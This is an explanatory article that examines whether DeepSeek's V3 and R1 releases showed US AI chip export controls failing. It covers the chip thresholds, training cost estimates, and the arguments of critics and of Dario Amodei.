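# DeepSeek and the debate over whether AI chip export controls work

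## What DeepSeek released and what the chip rules covered

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two language models, V3 and R1, which came close to the best American models on many tests. It estimated that the chip time to train V3 cost less than $6 million. By then the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for more than two years. Many commentators took the releases as proof that these export controls had failed. Others, most prominently Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that the releases made the controls more important. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the chips, the rules and DeepSeek's cost estimate.

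DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, co-founded the fund in 2015, and DeepSeek became a separate company in May 2023. A hedge fund can be a practical parent for an AI laboratory because firms that trade at high speed often run their own data centres and employ engineers solely to save nanoseconds, as the Washington think tank CSIS explained in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. High-Flyer had also bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the first controls existed.

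DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose chat model, on 26 December 2024, and few people other than specialists noticed. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The American company OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this kind, o1, only the previous September, and many observers assumed that its method was years ahead of any foreign competitor. R1 matched o1 or came close on several hard tests, at a price to users 27 times lower, according to *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (Ball, 2025). DeepSeek also published both models' weights, the numbers that define how a model behaves, so anyone could download and run the models.

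By 27 January DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That day shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell by about 17%, cutting the company's value by more than $600 billion. V3's cost figure had already been public for a month, so the news was R1 and the app. Nvidia's shares recovered most of the loss within weeks. The fall is evidence about how many chips investors expected the world to buy, not about whether the US can keep them out of China.

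### The rules, and the chips Nvidia made to fit them

The first controls date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began to require a licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and announced that it would refuse most applications. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) listed nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, faster military decision-making and mass surveillance as uses of advanced computing that the bureau wanted to limit. The same rule restricted the machines and expertise for making advanced chips, since a ban on sales would achieve little if China could produce the chips itself.

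The Bureau used two measurements to decide which chips counted. The first was computing speed, calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches by performing 300 trillion 16-bit operations or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The second was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). This speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and chips sit idle while they wait for each other's results.

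The rule's flaw was that it covered only chips that exceeded both limits. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the limits. But Nvidia could modify its existing chips, which contain tiny electrical fuses for switching off defective parts after manufacture. It blew some of the fuses on the A100, its best chip at the time, which slowed the links without reducing the computing speed. The resulting chip, the A800, was legal to sell to China. With some minor re-engineering, Nvidia did much the same to the newer H100 to make the H800.

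*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives the speed of the H800's links between chips as 400 gigabytes a second, against 900 for the H100. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models. Otherwise the two chips are similar. DeepSeek had to write its training software around the slower links, but each of its chips could do the calculations for training about as fast as the chips American laboratories had.

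Former officials told CSIS that people inside the government understood the problem by December 2022. The Bureau issued the fix ten months later, on 17 October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. The National Law Review noted that the Bureau dropped link speed as a test, so computing speed alone could bring a chip under the rule, and this covered the H800. The Bureau also added a measure of computing speed per unit of chip area and a lower tier of control that began at 2,400 for most large chips, half the old threshold. Export Compliance Daily quoted the Bureau's explanation that chips under the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

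Companies had complained that the 2022 controls came into force too abruptly. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Yet buyers had about a year to acquire the A800 and H800. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, though that total includes chips with little use in AI.

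After the 2023 rule, Nvidia made another version for China, the H20, which was still legal to sell there when R1 came out. Nvidia had to reduce the H20's computing speed to meet the new limit, but it no longer had any reason to slow the links between chips, as it had done for the previous version.

| Chip | What it gives up against the H100 | Legal to sell to China? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nothing | Never |
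| H800 | Link speed (400 instead of 900 gigabytes a second) | Until the October 2023 rule took effect |
| H20 | Computing speed | Yes, as of January 2025 |

In the weeks before R1's release, the outgoing Biden administration also issued its "diffusion framework", a complicated set of rules on the use of advanced chips around the world. It came too late to affect either model.

### The $5.6 million figure

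The number that made V3 famous comes from a short table and a paragraph in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and all the chips were H800s. The main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

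180,000 × 14.8 = 2,664,000 GPU-hours

Teaching the model to handle longer documents added 119,000 GPU-hours, and the last stage, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, added 5,000, for a total of 2,788,000. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million. It ran the training on 2,048 chips, so the 2,664,000 GPU-hours before those two stages works out to about 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

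The figure is the cost of the chip time for one model's final training run, at an assumed rental price. Directly after giving the figure, DeepSeek wrote that the total excluded earlier research and smaller experiments on model design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips and building facilities to house them.

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, tried to estimate the omitted costs in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Laboratories test ideas on many small models before they train a large one, and Lambert guessed that these experiments took two to four times the compute that DeepSeek reported, or roughly $11 million to $22 million at $2 an hour. The report also lists 139 technical authors, who have to be paid. Lambert put the cost of running DeepSeek for a year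 at something closer to $500 million, with wide error bars. The last stage of V3's training is listed at only $10,000, partly because DeepSeek generated examples for V3 with an early reasoning model from the R1 series, whose cost the table omits.

The figure is still a good measure of how much compute the final recipe needed, and it compares well with the same measure for other models. Lambert cites 30.8 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 405B, the largest open model from the American company Meta, which is more than eleven times the figure for V3's main stage. But much of the commentary in January 2025 used the figure to measure what it takes to become a company that can find such a recipe, and it is a very bad measure of that.

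### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3-Base, the version of V3 that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and a reward reinforces the ones that succeed. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason this way without any human examples of reasoning.

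For each problem in mathematics or coding, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward for a correct one, plus another for putting the working and the answer in the right format. Each answer then received a score relative to its group:

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, ignoring the format reward, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Nobody has to grade the working, and DeepSeek saved compute by not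 using a second large model to judge how well the first was doing.

Over about 10,400 rounds of this, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model wrote out longer reasoning and began to go back over its steps, but the reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was difficult to read. For R1, the team therefore added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning at the start, a large round of ordinary training on about 800,000 examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1 and 39.2% for V3. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.5%, against 75.7% for o1. The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

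The January 2025 version of the paper gave no training cost. DeepSeek disclosed one in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The updated *DeepSeek-R1* paper has the same breakdown: 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1, all on 512 H800s. At $2 an hour, the 147,000 GPU-hours come to $294,000. Headlines about a $300,000 model left out V3, the model R1 was built on, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out. V3 and R1 together come to about $5.87 million, which again covers only final training. The breakdown also excludes the hours the team spent first testing the method on a smaller model with A100 chips.

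Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s arrived before the ban on them took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. So if DeepSeek's account of its training is right, both models were trained on chips that the 2022 rule allowed and the 2023 rule would have blocked.

### What it would mean for the controls to work

Whether that counts as failure depends on what the controls were for, and people who argue about them have quite different things in mind.

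The most demanding standard is that no Chinese company should be able to build a model near the frontier. By that standard, V3 and R1 make the controls look like a clear failure. Ball thinks the standard was never sensible. In his view, the controls "were always unlikely to stop an individual Chinese company" from reaching a particular score, because a clever algorithm is knowledge, which can't be stopped at the border.

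A weaker standard is that the controls should raise China's costs and slow it down. CSIS takes roughly this view, and holds that controls can at best "slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts to get around them. This standard is much harder to test because it requires a comparison with a DeepSeek that could buy as many H100s as it wanted, and no such company exists.

Others care about the total number of chips in China. Training V3 took 2,048 chips for about two months. Serving a model to hundreds of millions of people, or running many experiments at once, takes far more, and Ball argues that the economic and military value comes from these uses. On this view, the relevant evidence is the number of chips imported, smuggled and made in China, and the quality of any one model matters little.

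Another test is whether the United States keeps its lead in AI, which is probably what most politicians mean by the controls working. It is the least direct of the four tests, because the lead also depends on how much American companies spend and how good Chinese researchers are. The lead could shrink even if the controls worked as intended, or last even if chips were widely getting past them.

The Bureau's stated aim, to limit what the Chinese military and security services can do with advanced computing, gets less attention than any of these, perhaps because outsiders can see so little of it. People who say the controls failed usually point to a near-frontier Chinese model, while people who defend them usually point to the number of chips and the future of the lead, so the two sides can agree on every date and figure above and still disagree about whether the controls work.

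## The case that DeepSeek showed the controls failing

Critics of the controls draw four arguments from DeepSeek: that better software can replace chips, that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive, that companies can get around limits on hardware, and that the controls cost American firms sales while speeding up China's own chip industry. Commentators often treat these as a single argument, but some are much stronger than others.

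### Better software instead of more chips

In January 2025, many people reasoned that if DeepSeek could nearly match the best models with so little compute, the number of chips a country owns must matter less than the US government had assumed. The strength of that argument depends on what reduced the compute needed for V3.

Most of V3's efficiency came from a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, or piece of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion for each token. A routing step scores the experts and picks the eight with the highest scores, which work alongside a shared part that processes every token. The router can easily send most tokens to the same few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. The *DeepSeek-V3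 Technical Report* describes correcting this after each training step by making overloaded experts slightly less likely to be picked and underloaded ones slightly more likely.

A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a model is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If all 671 billion parameters had worked on every token, the total would have been 18 times as large.

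DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory, the stored data about all earlier tokens that a language model uses to write each new one. In a long conversation, this data takes up much of a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. This mainly makes inference cheaper, so it explains DeepSeek's low prices more than its low training cost.

V3 did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can spoil the precision of every value that shares its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of values its own scale. It also regularly moved the running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

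Finally, because DeepSeek spread the experts over many machines, its chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. To reduce this delay, its engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe that feeds small batches of text into the model from both ends and pairs them up, so that a chip calculates for one batch while the other batch's data is in transit. Nearly all of the data exchange then overlapped with calculation.

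V3 matched or outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about an eleventh of the GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) warns that differences in chips and other methods complicate this comparison. But V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, about an eleventh of the 405 billion that Llama uses. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, so this difference can account for the whole gap. The 8-bit arithmetic and the scheduling probably did little more than offset the extra communication between chips that a mixture of experts requires.

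The argument is right that V3 needed far fewer chips than people expected of a model that good. The best reply is that a more efficient method makes every chip more useful, including the chips of whoever has the most. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American laboratory with ten times the compute could use them to train something much larger. (Amodei added that V3's cost was about where the existing trend would have put it.)

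Sanderson and colleagues studied which kinds of improvement depend on having a lot of compute. For each improvement, they estimated how many times more compute the older method would need to get the same result. The estimate was 20 to 50 times for the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, and 7 to 11 times for the mixture of experts. Both help mainly in large training runs. For improvements that help at any size, such as a better way of encoding word order, the estimate was about 1.7 times. If that pattern holds, a country short of chips can still make progress but gets less out of the most valuable ideas.

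Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments only weakly support this. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than V3, and didn't test a mixture of experts. Two methods that they expected to help only at large scale made the smaller model worse and barely changed the larger one's performance. They also conclude that hardware controls are "no silver bullet", because even under the strictest controls researchers could keep finding improvements that work at any size. That conclusion seems fair, but it is much weaker than the claim that software replaces chips.

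### Did scarcity drive the innovation?

John Villasenor went further two days after Nvidia's shares fell. In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), he argued that the controls may be accelerating China's progress. American companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew that they couldn't succeed by filling more buildings with hardware. In his words, "Scarcity fosters innovation." Villasenor made the argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate. (Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are donors to Brookings, which says that donations don't influence its authors' conclusions.)

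If the controls caused these inventions, the inventions should address the shortage the controls created. For V3, the most specific shortage was in the speed of links between chips, because Nvidia had slowed the H800's links but barely reduced its computing speed.

| Technique | Earlier work | Does it answer slow links? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google models, 2017 to 2021 | No, it adds traffic |
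| Compressed attention memory | DeepSeek's V2 (2024), and a 2019 Google method with the same aim | No, it saves memory |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Research papers from 2022 onwards | Partly, because 8-bit data is quicker to send |
| Scheduling and routing | Other scheduling methods, 2018 to 2023 | Yes, to a large extent |

Mixture of experts, the technique that saved the most compute, is the weakest evidence that export controls pushed DeepSeek to innovate. Google researchers were building large mixture-of-experts models before the United States restricted any AI chips, and they had more computing power than almost anyone. DeepSeek refined the idea by using smaller and more numerous experts. Compressed attention memory is more likely to be DeepSeek's own invention, but it reduces a cost that every company serving a chatbot has, with or without export controls.

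The scheduling and routing are the best evidence for Villasenor, because a company with unlimited H100s probably would not have taken so much trouble over them. Data moves about three times as fast between the eight chips inside one of DeepSeek's machines as it does between machines. DeepSeek therefore limited the router to sending each token to at most four machines. The token crosses the slow connection once per machine, and the faster links inside then pass it to the right chips. The engineers also set aside part of every chip to manage this traffic and wrote some of the code in instructions close to the hardware.

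Even so, Nvidia slowed the links inside each machine, not the ones between machines. American clusters of H100s commonly link their machines at the same speed as DeepSeek's, so anyone who spreads experts over many machines meets much the same bottleneck. The slower links inside each machine did affect another choice. Laboratories often split a single calculation across several chips, which then have to swap results constantly. Slow links would have made this method especially time-consuming, but DeepSeek saved enough memory to avoid it.

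A looser version of the argument is that a general shortage of chips makes engineers careful with compute of every kind. This is plausible but very hard to test, because DeepSeek would have had far less money than Google with or without export controls, and small companies everywhere have reason to be thrifty. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, doesn't seem to have thought the controls helped. Sanderson and colleagues quote him saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

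Villasenor also expects China to make its own leading chips eventually, and writes that it will then have a "powerful combination" of computing capacity and efficient algorithms. But if chips would make China that much stronger, withholding them until then has some value. To prove that the controls backfired, he would have to show that China gained more from the extra inventiveness than it lost from the missing compute, and nobody has measured either.

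### Getting round the limits

A month before V3 came out, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that limits on hardware were futile. They looked at public code and documents from Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, and did not discuss how DeepSeek trained V3.

The researchers' main case was Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that Tencent released in November 2024. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained it on H20s, the chip Nvidia designed to meet the 2023 limits. The code uses well-known methods for getting more out of limited hardware, including low-precision arithmetic and software that splits a model across many chips. On several tests the model did as well as or better than the leading open models the researchers compared it with. They also found that Tencent had named restricted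 chips, the A100 and H100, in material about other models. They concluded from the Hunyuan-Large case that a performance threshold for each chip becomes less effective as software improves. They suggested that the US government regularly train models on restricted hardware to learn what Chinese laboratories could do with it.

Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that the 2023 thresholds left a useful training chip, the H20, on sale. The H20 was legal, so its use doesn't show that anybody broke the rules. Companies could have bought the A100s before the ban, and Gupta and colleagues give stockpiling as one explanation.

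They also overstate the H20's performance, putting it at three-quarters of the H100's, a figure they took from a hardware news site. Measurements in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) imply a much lower figure. By the measure of computing speed that the export rules use, Nvidia's best chip of 2025 was 23.6 times as fast as the H20 and 3.54 times as fast as the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. The H20 therefore has about 15% of the speed of the H200, which calculates no faster than an H100. Tencent would have needed six or seven H20s to match the raw speed of one H100, though the H20's large memory makes up some of the difference in practice.

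That makes Tencent's engineering more impressive, but it also shows that this way around the limit is expensive. The H20's lower price makes up for part of the gap, but Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip still offered about five times as much computing speed per dollar. Hunyuan-Large has to count as a failure of the controls if their purpose was to make a near-frontier model impossible, but it can count as a success if the purpose was only to raise China's costs, since Tencent had to buy several chips to do the work of one better chip.

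Villasenor points to two other ways around the controls: buying controlled chips on a black market, and using chips remotely by renting them in a data centre abroad. How much these weaken the controls depends on how many chips they supply. Supporters of the controls mostly see them as gaps to close. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, raising reports of both on 3 December 2026 and concluding, "that door must be slammed shut". A critic can answer that officials have been closing gaps since 2022 and companies keep finding new ones. That is a serious objection, but it concerns how well the government writes and enforces its rules. DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, so they support only the criticism of how the rules are written.

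### Lost sales and China's self-reliance

The last argument would hold even if the controls kept out every chip. Chip companies use revenue from one generation of chips to pay for the next, and customers who write their software for one company's chips are reluctant to switch. On this view, a ban takes revenue from Nvidia and gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a large home market without their strongest competitor. The Chinese companies then improve and eventually sell to the rest of the world.

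Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made this case for years. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that on a 2025 earnings call he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" and said that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition only strengthened them abroad. In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On 1 December 2026, he wrote to House committees that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build its own industry.

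Two days later, Huang put it more cautiously in his written statement to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He wrote that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but also that America should get the best chips first and have more of them than anyone else. So the best-known opponent of tighter controls thinks the number of chips a country has matters a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek made chips unimportant.

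Nvidia would profit from selling to China, and by December 2026 Huang also had a credibility problem. He had long said confidently that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but lawmakers were now asking about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that was under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and denies wrongdoing. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that in nearly 12 hours of questioning in the House, he mostly answered that he didn't recall or didn't know. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of putting national security at risk to raise profits. This doesn't make his economic argument wrong, and members of the Trump administration share it, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from outside Nvidia.

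Some of the evidence comes from what happened when Washington eased the rules. From January 2026 the United States considered applications to sell H200s to China one by one, and it approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without saying why. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending its approval.

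This complicates Huang's argument. If sales made China dependent on American chips and weakened its own industry, Beijing could see that too, and it held back chips that its companies badly wanted. Beijing therefore caused some of Nvidia's lost sales. Chinese leaders had also made self-reliance in chips a national goal years before 2022. A defender of Huang can reply that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers, and that easing them in 2026 came too late to change its mind. That may well be true, but it is an argument against having started the controls, and it gives little reason to think that dropping them now would win the market back.

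Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT make the long-run case. They write that there is "little current or historical evidence" that a performance gap created by export controls will last long. Their main example is Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution but failed to stop rivals in Europe and the United States from acquiring the technology. They think continued investment in research is the better way to stay ahead.

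The precedent is suggestive, but Britain's rivals needed decades to catch up, and a mechanic who emigrated could rebuild a spinning machine from memory, which nobody can do with an advanced chip factory. The same paper also has evidence that the gap could widen. The 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, so a buyer stuck at a fixed limit falls further behind each year unless Chinese chips improve as quickly. China also has to make enough chips, whatever their quality. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027.

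## Amodei's case that the controls had not failed

Dario Amodei answered the critics in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. He had called for stricter chip controls a few weeks earlier, and now argued that V3 and R1 strengthened the case for them. He argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the need for chips, and gave separate reasons why DeepSeek had managed to get enough of them.

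### Why savings go into better models

Amodei starts with scaling laws, the pattern in which models improve fairly smoothly as developers use more compute to train them. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, which Amodei calls compute multipliers. With a 2x multiplier, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that leading laboratories regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x.

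With a 2x multiplier, a company that has $100 million can either build the 60% model for $50 million and keep the rest, or spend the full amount on a model that used to cost $200 million. On Amodei's curve, the second model solves about 66% of the tasks. He says companies typically spend the full amount, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, reached the same conclusion in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*.

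*DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that if Henry Ford had found a way to make his cars go ten times as far on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. That holds only if people respond by driving more than ten times as far. The equivalent has more or less happened in AI. CSIS cites estimates that the compute needed for a given result was falling about 3x a year while the compute developers used was growing 4.6x a year.

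Amodei explained R1 differently. He thought that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was still spending little on it, and that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore make a good reasoning model, and he guessed that R1 had been very cheap to make once V3 existed. In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected the opposite, suggesting that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because doing so would reveal how many chips it had. The $294,000 cost that DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025 supports Amodei's guess. He also expected the low spending to end soon, with companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this stage too.

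### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei's main calculation compares V3 with American models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he describes as seven to ten months older. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given quality falls about 4x a year and treats the gap as roughly a year, so an equally good model should have cost about 4x less by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He also judges V3 to be worse than the American models by about 2x on the scaling curve, which means that they could have matched its quality with half the spending. On trend, V3 should therefore have been

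4 × 2 = 8 times cheaper

Anthropic has never published the exact cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Amodei says it was a few tens of millions of dollars. If it was $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was 5.4 times cheaper, a smaller saving than the trend predicts. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Amodei's figure of 4x a year is a guess, but it has some outside support. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim say that better algorithms halve the compute needed about every eight months and that better hardware doubles performance per dollar every two years. Together, these rates work out to 4x a year. Epoch AI estimates about 3x for algorithms alone. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a range equivalent to 1.8x to 5.3x a year, and Patel and colleagues attribute a figure of 10x to Amodei, though he wrote 4x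 in his essay.

The table shows how the answer changes with the yearly rate, assuming V3 came out a year after a $30 million American model and was 2x worse.

| Yearly fall in cost | On-trend saving | On-trend cost of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | $7.5 million |
| 3x | 6x | $5.0 million |
| 4x | 8x | $3.8 million |
| 10x | 20x | $1.5 million |

If costs fell 2x a year, V3 was ahead of the trend; at 3x it was roughly on it, and at 10x it was well behind. The 2x penalty for quality matters just as much. Patel and colleagues accept that V3 beats GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Amodei groups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If V3 was as good as the American models, every saving in the table halves, and V3 comes out somewhat ahead of the trend even at Amodei's 4x. Rounding the gap up to a year also matters. Over seven to ten months, a fall of 4x a year comes to only 2.2x to 3.2x, which puts V3 about on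 trend with the 2x penalty included.

So the numbers don't support a claim as strong as "not even on trend." But the popular story that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions is wrong under any plausible numbers. Even if costs fell only 2x a year, V3 was as good as Claude, and Claude cost $50 million, DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of four or five, not hundreds. CSIS also found V3's efficiency consistent with the existing trend. Both CSIS and Amodei were surprised, though, that a Chinese company got there first.

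This argument answers the claim that chips no longer matter, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the controls were working. A Chinese company keeping up with the worldwide trend two years after the United States restricted chip exports to China would also be expected if the restrictions had done nothing.

### The chips DeepSeek already had

Amodei answered that DeepSeek had plenty of chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with its parent, High-Flyer. These included about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. The rest were mainly H20s, which SemiAnalysis put at 30,000, according to CSIS. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021. The estimate relies on anonymous industry sources, and DeepSeek had not confirmed it. If it is right, V3's training run used about 4% of the Hopper chips.

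Amodei valued the 50,000 chips at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American laboratories had two to three times as many. He concluded that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than they were and that the controls were not the main reason it had innovated.

Counting chips this way overstates DeepSeek's computing power. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing speed, so 30,000 of them are equivalent to about 4,500 H100s, and the whole Hopper stock to about 24,500. If the American laboratories mostly had full-speed chips, their advantage in training was more like four to six times. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei called the H20 unsuitable for training and said DeepSeek couldn't have made V3 with it. He did think the H20 was good for inference, which makes up much of the work of training a reasoning model, and he wanted the chip banned.

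The estimate included H100s, which Nvidia was never allowed to sell to China, so Amodei thought that any DeepSeek had must have come through smugglers or a shell company abroad. Nvidia, which had a strong interest in saying so, stated that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". Both could be right if DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s and used H100s for other things.

Most of the other chips reached DeepSeek legally, which is the basis for the argument that controls act with a delay. A ban stops new purchases, but the chips already in China keep running. RAND points out that if the US government had banned the H800 at the start, DeepSeek would have had to use something like the H20, which it says is 6.7 times slower than the H100. At that speed, V3's 54 days of main training would have taken about a year on the same number of chips, and finishing in 54 days would have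 required about 13,700 chips.

The Foundation for American Innovation expected the controls' effect to grow over time. The October 2023 rule set the limit at roughly the level of the H100, and Nvidia was just starting to fill orders for the next generation, Blackwell. As American companies moved to newer chips, Chinese companies would be running old ones that use more electricity and eventually need replacing.

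This is reasonable, but it can be used to excuse any Chinese success unless somebody says when the delay ends. The think tank did say that the controls would have more effect in the coming years, and Amodei expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of computing clusters.

His allies also had their own reasons. Lin and Heim at RAND were most concerned with experiments, because a laboratory with more chips can run more of them. They argued that if scarcity drove innovation, as some argued, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field. This is a little too simple, since start-ups also lack money and staff, and DeepSeek had come close to the leaders with fewer chips. Gregory Allen at CSIS was more doubtful about the future. He thought controls could still help, but only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC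 from offering a workable alternative to Nvidia. He called both "exceedingly difficult".

RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation also cite Liang Wenfeng's complaint that chip bans, not money, were DeepSeek's problem. They take it as proof that the controls were hurting the company, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that DeepSeek was barely more constrained than its American rivals. If he is right, the controls had done little by January 2025, but if DeepSeek was already badly short of chips, V3 was a more impressive feat than he allowed.

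Both views can be right only if DeepSeek had enough chips for the models it had just made but too few for the ones it wanted to make next. Liang's remark fits that reading, though he gave no figures. If so, January 2025 was too early for Amodei to say that the controls were "actually working". His evidence was that without them DeepSeek would have had a full fleet of H100s. That shows that the controls had changed which chips DeepSeek owned, but most people mean more than that when they say the controls work.

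### Millions of chips

Amodei was relaxed about 50,000 chips because he thought it would take millions, and at least tens of billions of dollars, to make AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. He thought this would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, there would be two leading powers, and he feared that China would pull ahead by putting more of its talent, money and industry into military uses. If China didn't get them, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a while, and might keep the lead for good because AI systems can help build better ones.

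On this view, the controls were aimed at quantities much larger than a few tens of thousands of chips. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. His figures imply a price of roughly $20,000 per chip, so a million chips would cost about $20 billion. Later evidence on smuggling is the best test of whether he was right about that limit.

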